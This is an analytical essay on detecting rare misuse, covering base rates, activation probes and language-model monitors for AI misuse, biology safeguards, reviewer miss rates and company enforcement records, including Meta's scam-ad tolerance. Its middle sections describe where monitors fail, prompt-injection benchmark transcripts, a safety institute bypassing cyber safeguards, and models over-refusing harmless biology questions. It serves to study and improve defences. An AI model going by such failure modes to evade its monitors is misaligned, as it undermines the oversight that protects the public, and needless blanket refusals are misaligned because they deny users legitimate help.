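After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials considered searching commercial and government records for patterns that would reveal terrorists. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that methods that detect card fraud would fail to detect terrorists. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked on information policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

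Models have few examples of rare harms to learn from. Fraud models learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, but the United States had one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each with a different plan, so a model had no stable pattern to learn. Investigators could search for unusual behaviour instead, but nearly everyone is unusual in some way, and a terrorist could avoid attention by acting normally.

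Jonas and Harper also pointed out that a test with 99% accuracy, applied to 300 million people, would wrongly mark about 3 million as possible terrorists. Marketing companies accept worse accuracy because a wasted letter costs them about a dollar, but a wrongful investigation takes up an officer's time and intrudes on an innocent person's life. In terms of the threshold rule, they thought C_FP was much too high for such a weak signal.

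Jonas and Harper's main example was a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, made shortly after the September 11 attacks. Asher searched American records for people with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion, and found 1,200 names. Five of them were among the hijackers. Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99% of the list was wrong even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how.

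The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. Five in 1,200 is a precision of about 0.4%, forty times society's threshold in the invented AI example. If the list had existed before the attacks, and a discreet check on each name had cost $100, checking all 1,200 would have cost $120,000, an obvious bargain. A better objection to the list is that Asher chose the characteristics after the attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would have predicted them. A list based on religion also does harm that the $100 doesn't include.

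Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the hijackers were already known to the CIA, lived in the United States under their own names, and shared addresses, phone numbers or payment cards with others in the plot. AI companies can do the same by linking accounts that share a card or device, but they need a first suspect, and someone who works alone may have no connections to follow.

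Kim Taipale, who ran a policy research centre, replied to them in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale argued that a system could learn from the more common steps that precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons, and that experts could act out plausible plots to create examples. Taipale accepted that a single test would mostly flag innocent people, but said that real systems use several. A cheap first test keeps many cases, a more accurate and expensive one removes most of the false alarms, and investigators see only what remains. When they confirm a suspect, they can follow that person's connections to accomplices the earlier tests missed.

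Taipale said more research was needed to show whether this would be affordable in practice. Harper (2007) told the Senate that the secrecy of government programmes made it hard to tell whether their data mining was effective.

### What a model that reads can do

Language models strengthen Taipale's side of the argument. Jonas and Harper wrote about records of purchases, travel and phone calls, which are only loosely connected to a plot, but an AI provider can read the customer's questions. Experts can describe dangerous requests in advance and write examples of them, so a detector doesn't need a long history of biological attacks to learn from. This answers much of the objection about missing patterns well, though experts may not anticipate a new method.

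Reading the content doesn't remove the base-rate problem. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives the example of software that identifies a document's language. It scores 99% on a test with equal numbers of documents in the target language and in others. On 100 billion web documents, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would find about 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in a rare language and wrongly flag 10 million others.

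A second model can greatly reduce the work of handling the false flags, but how much depends on its own false-alarm rate. That rate can be hard to see from F1, the usual summary score, which combines precision and recall. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models on simulated company records that contained a few insider threats. DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B had the same F1, but their false-alarm rates on ordinary behaviour were 2.1% and 81.3%. DeepSeek flagged three people and Llama flagged 41. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) found a similar problem with models that check conversations. Two models with nearly equal F1 caught 78.6% and 46.6% of harmful requests when false alarms were limited to 5%.

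Suppose the AI provider passes its 10,009 flags to a second model that keeps 90% of the real attempts. If the second model's false-alarm rate is 2.1%, about eight real attempts and 210 false flags reach the human reviewers. Reading them takes about 55 hours instead of 2,500, and precision rises to 3.7%. If the rate is 81.3%, the reviewers still get more than 8,000 false flags and need over 2,000 hours.

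With the better second model, the company pays $21,000 for 210 false alarms and avoids about $81,000 in expected losses, so acting on the remaining flags is profitable even at its private threshold of 1%. The company breaks even if the second model clears roughly 92% of the false flags. Cheap screening can therefore bring the company's interests closer to society's without any new law, although the company will still want to ignore individual customers whose risk stays between 0.01% and 1%.

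These figures are probably optimistic. The 2.1% rate comes from ordinary simulated behaviour, but the second model would see only accounts the first had already flagged. If both models read the same text, they may also make the same mistakes. Some false flags will come from scientists who ask exactly what an attacker would ask, and better analysis of the text can't separate the two if they differ only in intent. The provider then needs outside evidence, such as where the customer works and whether the project exists.

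Each extra test can also miss real attempts. If two tests each flag 90% of real attempts and their errors are independent, both will flag only about 81%. Taipale proposed recovering the lost cases through their links to confirmed suspects, which assumes that serious attacks need an organisation. Righetti's scenario involves one person or a very small group, so there may be nobody else to lead investigators back to the account. If the second model wrongly clears such a person, reviewers will not see the case, and the provider's records will not show the mistake.

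## Tests of misuse detectors and human reviewers

A provider can't work out its recall from its own records, but it can run a detector on conversations that experts or other AI models have already labelled harmful or harmless, and count the mistakes. Developers and academics have published such tests for most stages of detection, and psychologists have spent two decades testing how well people find rare things.

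### Probes that monitor a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations instead of on the text of a conversation. The model produces the activations anyway, so a probe can check every token (a word or part of a word) with little extra computation.

In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection AI published a probe that detects cyber misuse of its model Beam (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). At each token, the probe takes activations from selected layers of Beam, compresses them into a shorter list of numbers, and uses that list to update a running memory of the conversation. From this memory it calculates a harm score between 0 and 1. The score can cross the threshold halfway through a sentence, as the request becomes clear, and can drop again if Beam refuses.

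The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled segments of conversation, each containing one request, action or explanation. Another AI model labelled the segments by answering a fixed series of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy. If its answers conflicted, it left the segment unlabelled, and the researchers excluded that segment from training and testing.

The main test used 6,282 conversations in which an AI agent carried out a task, 2,828 of which contained something harmful. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate calibration set. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful segments in the test and flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor, caught 72.7% of the harmful segments.

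Some of that gap is probably because the probe was trained on labels from the same labeller that labelled the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written description of the policy. The test also left out ambiguous segments, which made it easier than real traffic for both.

A 5% false-alarm rate may be tolerable when a flag only triggers another automated check, but it would overwhelm human reviewers. Suppose the provider in the earlier example, which has 10 million accounts, handles one conversation per account per day. A 5% rate would produce 500,000 false flags a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 125,000 hours, a day's work for more than 15,000 people.

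Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false flags than that, because the harmless conversations in the calibration set were challenging. Of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% at the same threshold and 0.09% at a stricter threshold set to flag 1% of the challenging conversations. Even at the stricter threshold, the provider would get 9,000 false flags a day, enough to occupy about 280 full-time reviewers.

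Kimi K3 flagged only one of the coding sessions at the looser threshold, but it scored each session as a whole, so it had fewer chances to raise a false alarm. It also did well on single requests from a public test whose harmless examples were also about cybersecurity. At the stricter threshold, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged one harmless request out of 750, or 0.13%. One false flag is too few to estimate a rate well, but a provider looking for very rare attacks might reasonably give up ten points of recall for a much lower false-alarm rate.

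A provider can also use both, by having a probe, which takes little compute, pick out suspicious conversations for a slower model to check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. The first stage screens the traffic with the simplest kind of probe, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier that examines both the request and the answer.

Probes are less reliable on conversations unlike those in their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google's work, found that probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones. In Reflection AI's tests, both the probe and the text monitors became less accurate as conversations grew longer, and real customer traffic was harder than synthetic data. The loss of accuracy in long conversations matters for biology, where OpenAI expects an attacker to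 need help over weeks.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed an automated attacker's successful attacks on Beam. The attacker had succeeded in 8.27% of all its attempts without the probe, and 0.56% would have succeeded unflagged with it. But the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to it. All these results concern cyber misuse. Alfano and colleagues say that a probe for biological weapons would need its own training data, policy and tests.

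### Flags on requests that the model refuses

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether and when monitors raise an alarm. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of the harmful ones, a user makes requests that look innocent individually but add up to a harmful task. In others, a third party has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitors were allowed to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

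Within that limit, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful tasks that users had split up. Results on the hidden instructions depended on what the monitor rated. One monitor distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones about as well as chance when it rated the purpose of all the tasks together, but it caught 99.7% of the harmful transcripts when it rated the agent's latest action instead.

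The timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's first flag as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. On the split-up tasks, first flags from the monitors that judged actions were timely in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts. These monitors mostly flagged too early, during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

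The researchers also made copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses. In one set, it refuses instead of taking its first harmful step. The monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most of the language models tested, far above the 10% limit. A monitor that followed the whole conversation typically gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10.

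Whether a detector should flag a request that the model refuses depends on what the provider does with the flag. Blocking a reply is pointless if the model was going to refuse anyway, and sending every such case to a reviewer would be expensive. Pramod and colleagues therefore count these flags as false alarms. But a person who asks for help with a weapon and is refused may be someone an investigator should know about, particularly if they keep trying. It would help to score the user's requests separately from the model's replies, as Reflection AI's probe does.

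These transcripts are artificial. One AI model wrote the agent's side in all of them and simulated its tools. Other models marked where the harm began in the split-up tasks. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message only 67.5% of the time, so the timing results are less certain than the basic detection rates.

### Accuracy figures for biology

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives accuracy figures for both stages of an earlier version of the biology monitoring now used with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested the first stage, a fast topic classifier, on machine-labeled examples representative of ordinary traffic, and chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology content. The classifier caught 96% of that content (recall), and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology (precision). The false flags did little harm because they only sent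 conversations about other topics to the second stage.

The reasoning model in the second stage had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% for weapons content and dual-use help that would give a user real uplift. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including borderline dual-use cases and attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Biology experts labelled every example by hand. If the two stages performed as they did in these tests and made independent mistakes, together they would catch about 80% of the dangerous content.

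The 64.7% precision is harder to interpret, because the card doesn't give the share of test examples that were harmful. If half were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the acceptable examples. If a tenth were, it wrongly flagged about 5%. Either way, precision would be far lower in real traffic, where dangerous requests are much rarer.

In the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that experts testing the biology safeguards could get the model itself to fail if they kept trying, but that the reasoning monitor identified the serious cases and the final system blocked them. The card doesn't give a recall figure to compare with the one from 2025.

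The GPT-6 Astra card has figures for how the model answers biology requests on its own, before any monitor intervenes:

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |

Astra was the safest of the three on dangerous requests, but it refused twice as many harmless ones as Sol did. OpenAI drew the test requests from production traffic, attacks by testers and synthetic data.

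With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. SecureBio may have a different standard from Astra's developer for what a model should refuse. It has also noted that the answers a model gives can vary a lot in risk, so the 17% of requests that Astra didn't refuse did not all lead to dangerous answers. Still, Astra's score was at least 14 points lower when someone outside the company chose the questions.

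Some outside tests do not measure detection. SecureBio ran the tests in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, because it wanted to find out what the model could do.

Anthropic has published more about false alarms than about misses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of its classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Since nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, this increase is a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm rate, but not of recall, the share of harmful conversations the classifiers catch.

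The company accepted a much higher rate when it released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including many that were clearly harmless. Blocked questions went to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which produced the 85% cut in biology blocks mentioned earlier. It still blocked a "safety margin" of questions that are very likely harmless but too close to dual-use research to allow. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much recall fell, if at all.

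False alarms can also fall because the rules have changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the company now lets customers use the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity too, and Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards are still more likely to block a request than those on Opus 5.

### How people miss rare targets

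Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop trusting the alarms, as Axelsson feared. Psychologists have since found a related problem in visual search experiments, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in the images people searched. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms. In the invented example of ten attempts among 10 million accounts, only 0.09% of the cases in the review queue were real, less than a tenth of the 1% rate in Wolfe's study.

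*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main explanation for this effect. When targets become rare, people can tell them from harmless objects about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before reporting one. They may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices, so hiring experts wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

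Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to people thinking about something else. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people got better at spotting rare targets when some targets carried larger rewards than others, but how often a target appeared still affected their performance more than the reward did.

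Feedback may affect whether reviewers at an AI company become reluctant to report rare misuse. In several experiments, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when researchers told them after each answer whether they were right. Repeatedly hearing that they were right to report nothing teaches people to expect nothing. In some tasks where people sorted items into categories without feedback, the effect reversed, and they began to count milder examples as real ones became rarer.

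Reviewers of possible weapons projects seldom learn whether a case they dismissed was dangerous, so the low-prevalence effect may be weaker for them than for airport screeners. They might even start escalating conversations about ordinary virology. But if managers keep telling them that their escalations were false alarms, they will probably become more reluctant to escalate. These experiments mostly used pictures, and reading a long technical conversation is a different task, so the 30% miss rate is a reason for concern but not a reliable estimate of how often these reviewers would miss dangerous cases.

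Many of the obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which researchers made people wait before answering, filmed them, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. None of these removed the effect. Having two people check each image helped in some studies but not in others.

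Wolfe and colleagues found one method that worked. They interrupted the search with a short run of images in which targets were common, and told people how they had done on each. People then missed fewer rare targets in the rest of the session, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they also raised more false alarms.

### Planting test cases

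Many countries require airports to use a continuous version of this method. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Airports use the results to train screeners and score each one, and anyone whose monthly score falls below a set standard must retrain.

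Becker and colleagues tested whether scattered test cases also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the other 250, with hardly any more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and that feedback alone couldn't explain it.

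The test cases helped only when they resembled the real targets. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the test displays. If a company's test cases all involved one kind of pathogen, they might do little to help a reviewer notice a different kind. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to a set of scans did not improve detection over having two people check each scan.

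Planted test cases also let the provider measure recall, because it knows how many it planted. Suppose it adds 100 realistic cases to the hypothetical queue of 10,009 flags, and reviewers escalate 70. The reviewers' estimated recall on such cases is 70%, with a 95% confidence range of about 60% to 78%. The test adds about 25 hours to the 2,500 hours of review. It also raises the share of harmful-looking cases in the queue from 0.09% to about 1.1%, which might make reviewers more alert.

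Planted cases that the provider adds directly to the review queue test only the reviewers, because those cases skip the automated stages. To test the whole system, staff would have to open test accounts and use the model as a customer would. If the automated stages caught 80% of those cases, as in the estimate from OpenAI's 2025 figures, and reviewers escalated 70% of what reached them, the whole system would find only 56% of the cases.

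The test accounts would need a believable history, such as months of ordinary use and a plausible employer. If reviewers learned to recognise the tests, their scores would rise even if they handled real cases no better. The provider would also need to keep a separate list of the test accounts so that nobody reported one to the police.

The larger problem is that defenders write the test cases, and real attackers may behave differently. Suppose a system catches 90% of attempts that resemble its test cases and 20% of those that don't. If four in five real attempts resemble the test cases, the system catches 76% of real attempts. If only three in ten do, it catches 41%. The test score is 90% in both cases, and the provider has no good way to find out how many real attempts resemble its test cases.

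Including real cases in a test helps only partly. OpenAI's test set for the Astra monitors includes conversations that its investigators want the monitors to catch, along with borderline cases from real traffic and synthetic ones. But investigators can only supply conversations they have found, so the set may still lack attempts of a kind nobody has noticed. Pramod and colleagues likewise say that a good score on their benchmark is no evidence of how a monitor would perform against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

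Outside testers can find weaknesses that the builders didn't expect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. It succeeded on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

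A bad score is therefore more informative than a good one. If a detector misses simple planted cases, it will probably miss a careful attacker too, and the provider can fix that weakness without waiting for a real attack. If it catches nearly all the planted cases, the provider still doesn't know how well it would detect an attacker whose methods nobody thought to test.

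## What company records show about enforcement priorities

Tests show what a detector can find, but outsiders have to rely on enforcement records to see how companies use their detectors. Most of these records are simple counts.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. For the second half of 2024, it reported 1.1 million bans (Anthropic, 2025).

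| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Part of the rise in bans may come from a change in what the company counts. Anthropic (2025) described the bans in August 2025 as enforcement of its usage policy alone. In its next report, it also mentioned breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its rules on which countries it serves. The total then rose almost eightfold in six months while that description stayed the same, so most of the growth must have another cause, which Anthropic doesn't give.

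The total of 11.4 million bans doesn't show how much severe misuse Anthropic caught, because a ban for using Claude from an unsupported country counts the same as a ban for trying to make a pathogen. If 100 of those bans had concerned biological weapons, the published figure, which is rounded to the nearest 100,000, would look the same without them.

Only banned users can appeal, so appeals provide a little evidence about wrongful bans and none about abusers Anthropic failed to catch. Anthropic reversed about 0.4% of its bans in early 2026, but most banned users never appealed. Card thieves have little reason to appeal, and some honest customers probably switched to a competitor instead. The share of appeals that succeeded also tripled, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

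Anthropic's page gives separate figures for only one kind of harm, child safety. In a study of cyberattacks, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This number is closer to a count of severe misuse, but it includes only the accounts that Anthropic had enough detail to assess thoroughly.

Biological misuse is one of seven areas of harm in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the company says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The number of cases in the report therefore doesn't show how often such misuse happens.

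OpenAI's headline figures don't include a total for banned accounts. Its *Trust & transparency* page covers government requests for user data, child safety, and the reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires. Those EU reports sort enforcement actions by category, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that they cover only users in the EU, that one piece of content can lead to several actions, and that OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions. OpenAI also publishes case studies, which in February 2026 included romance scammers, fake law firms and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

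Google publishes much larger totals for its older businesses, including 8.3 billion ads blocked in 2025 and 20.7 million YouTube videos removed in the second half of that year, but its headline figures don't include banned Gemini accounts. It also suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025 and stopped more than 99% of violating ads before they ran, according to MediaPost's *Google Used AI To Help It Block 8.3B Malicious Ads*. The 99% covers only ads that Google eventually recognised as violations, so it doesn't measure the share of all violating ads that Google stopped.

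None of the three companies includes a count of biological cases in its headline figures. Such a count would be ambiguous, because it could fall if people made fewer attempts or if the company got worse at detecting them.

### OpenAI's rule for repeated requests

Companies' written rules are more informative than their totals. Under one such rule, OpenAI assigns a risk level to requests from developers, the businesses that build its models into their own products. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

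OpenAI introduced these checks with GPT-5 in 2025, and the written steps still name only that model. The rule appears to cover later models too, since *Safety checks*, OpenAI's June 2026 version of the same guidance, lists it under "GPT-5 and forward", and it was still in the documentation in late November, next to sample code for GPT-6.1. OpenAI says its criteria may change and that it may currently block users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for cyber misuse, under which OpenAI can suspend access for seven days.

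Companies have good reasons to wait for repeated flags before acting. When attacks are very rare, a single flag is usually a false alarm, and an honest developer may need a few days to find the user who caused it. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI also expects serious attackers to come back, and therefore concentrated on prolonged malicious use instead of trying to block every question that might be dangerous.

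But a count of flags also depends on how many users a customer has. Suppose a homework app sends OpenAI 50,000 biology questions a day, and the classifier wrongly rates one in 10,000 of them as high-risk. The app will get 35 flags a week even if none of its users are dangerous, while an attacker who asks one very dangerous question through another app will produce only one. OpenAI's guidance for developers doesn't specify how many flags count as repeated, or whether the number depends on a customer's traffic.

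Besides withholding an answer, OpenAI can block a person from its models after a single request if it is highly confident that they have broken its rules. This works only if the developer has attached an identifier to each user's requests, which OpenAI recommends but doesn't require. The developer also has to stop the blocked person from opening a new account.

OpenAI seems to have become stricter about single offences on ChatGPT. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings, and could close the account after repeated misuse. Its two examples of "egregious" violations that would lead to termination were uploading child sexual abuse material and repeatedly uploading other prohibited content. By April 2026, OpenAI had a zero-tolerance policy on help with violence and aimed to revoke access immediately after any bannable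 offence. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists both severity and past violations among the factors the company considers.

Some requests would worry an expert but are too ambiguous to prove a violation, which makes them harder to handle. The system may block the answer but take no further action against the user. OpenAI also runs temporary extra checks on every request from an account that has recently sent many risky biology or cybersecurity requests. Because these checks depend on recent use, they are fair to a researcher who has had an unusual week but less suited to a project that lasts for months.

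Repetition also matters in several of Google's rules. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations may lead to restrictions for users. For developers, its *Abuse monitoring* combines automated scans with a manual process for projects that "consistently" look suspicious. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) allows the company to cut off customers for repeated or serious abuse, so one serious case can be enough.

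Under the cost rule in the earlier section, a single question can justify human review if the possible harm is great enough. A system could account for this by scoring each request for severity. If ten points triggered a review, a borderline question might score one point and an explicit request for help with a weapon might score ten.

### Meta's tolerance of scam ads

Outsiders seldom see how a company applies its rules when enforcement costs it money, but leaked documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, show this. Reuters described the documents in November and December 2025, in articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

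Late in 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. By the formula in the earlier section, that threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer alone. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would keep all of them, including about 90 scammers, to avoid banning about ten honest businesses.

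Meta made suspected scammers below the 95% threshold pay more for ads by requiring them to bid higher to win its ad auctions. This should reduce the number of scam ads, but Meta also earns more from each one it still sells. Meta says its tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of the year. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads counted towards the limit. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads that it thought carried the most legal risk. Even if the team had made no mistakes, it could have removed only about 4% of that income before reaching the limit.

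Meta tolerated more violations from large advertisers than from small ones. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

Meta chose which scams to pursue according to its commercial interests. In 2022 it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus mainly on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities or major brands. According to one document, these scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, which could reduce engagement and revenue. Yet by early 2023 Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It also restricted safety staff's use of computing power because it was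 devoting so much to virtual reality and AI.

According to Meta's documents about China, Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on ads aimed at people in other countries. Meta calculated that 19% of this money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It assigned a special team to the problem, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. After what one document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), Meta asked the team to pause its work and then disbanded it. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

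In May 2025 a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese partners whose accounts were running many of the banned ads. A colleague answered that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high".

Meta disputes much of this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, and said the true figure was lower but declined to provide it. He said Meta made the estimate to check its plans for spending on fraud prevention, and then went ahead with that spending. He also said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. According to Stone, user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. He denied that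 Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to, and said the company had greatly expanded its anti-scam staff in recent years.

On China, Stone said the special team was always meant to be temporary. Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it, but had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them, and brought back the freeze on new agencies in late 2024. Stone also said the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud, according to *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025).

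The 58% fall is Meta's best evidence, but reports can also fall because people stop bothering to file them. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Those reports were about messages rather than ads, but that experience is unlikely to encourage users to report scams again. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publishes how common scams are, so outsiders can't easily check whether they have declined.

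Stone's objection to the 10% estimate is plausible, but it doesn't affect the evidence about the 95% threshold or the 500 strikes. The China figures are also hard to dismiss, although new agencies and changes in scammers' methods may explain part of the later rise.

### Who bears the loss

Scam ads meet most of the conditions that make card fraud manageable, since they are very frequent, victims often complain, and each victim's loss is limited. The main difference is that the victim bears the loss. Meta keeps the advertising fee even when someone sends their savings to a fake investment adviser.

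In 2024, Taiwan's regulators required Meta to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there, and the company rushed to comply before the deadline. Taiwan's digital ministry says that stricter rules reduced investment scam ads by 96%. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. But many of the blocked ads ran more often in other countries, so Meta recovered much of the revenue.

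Meta estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue. It expected to pay up to $1 billion in fines for scam ads. According to the documents, it decided to adopt full verification only where the law required it.

Incentives don't explain everything, though. Google also gets most of its revenue from advertising, but it announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%. A high threshold for bans also protects honest small businesses that depend on Meta to reach customers. Still, the documents are good evidence that a company can tolerate a lot of ordinary fraud when its users bear the losses. The gap in detection may therefore depend on who bears the losses when abuse is missed, as well as on how rare and severe the harm is.

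Unlike Meta, AI companies earn almost nothing from dangerous users. Suppose the 10 million accounts in the earlier example, which included ten real attempts, each pay $200 a month. Banning the nine attackers that the detector found would cost the provider $21,600 a year in revenue, while banning the roughly 10,000 innocent customers flagged along with them would cost $24 million. The provider therefore has a strong financial reason to avoid losing customers who resemble attackers.

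There is some evidence of this pressure at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that executives told staff models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. The executives may have been concerned about the researchers as well as sales. Anthropic, on the other hand, launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which is hard to explain as an attempt to maximise short-term revenue.

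The comparison with Meta is closer for OpenAI's large business customers. Suppose one person misuses an app with 50,000 paying users, and the app's developer hasn't attached user identifiers to requests. OpenAI can block individual answers, but it can't ban that person without cutting off the whole app, so it faces a choice much like Meta's over its biggest advertisers. No public evidence shows that OpenAI gives large customers extra chances, but its headline figures don't show how many organisations it has cut off or how large they were.

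OpenAI also now sells ads in ChatGPT, so it could profit from scam ads as Meta has. But revenue from scam ads wouldn't make a user with a weapons project more valuable to the company.

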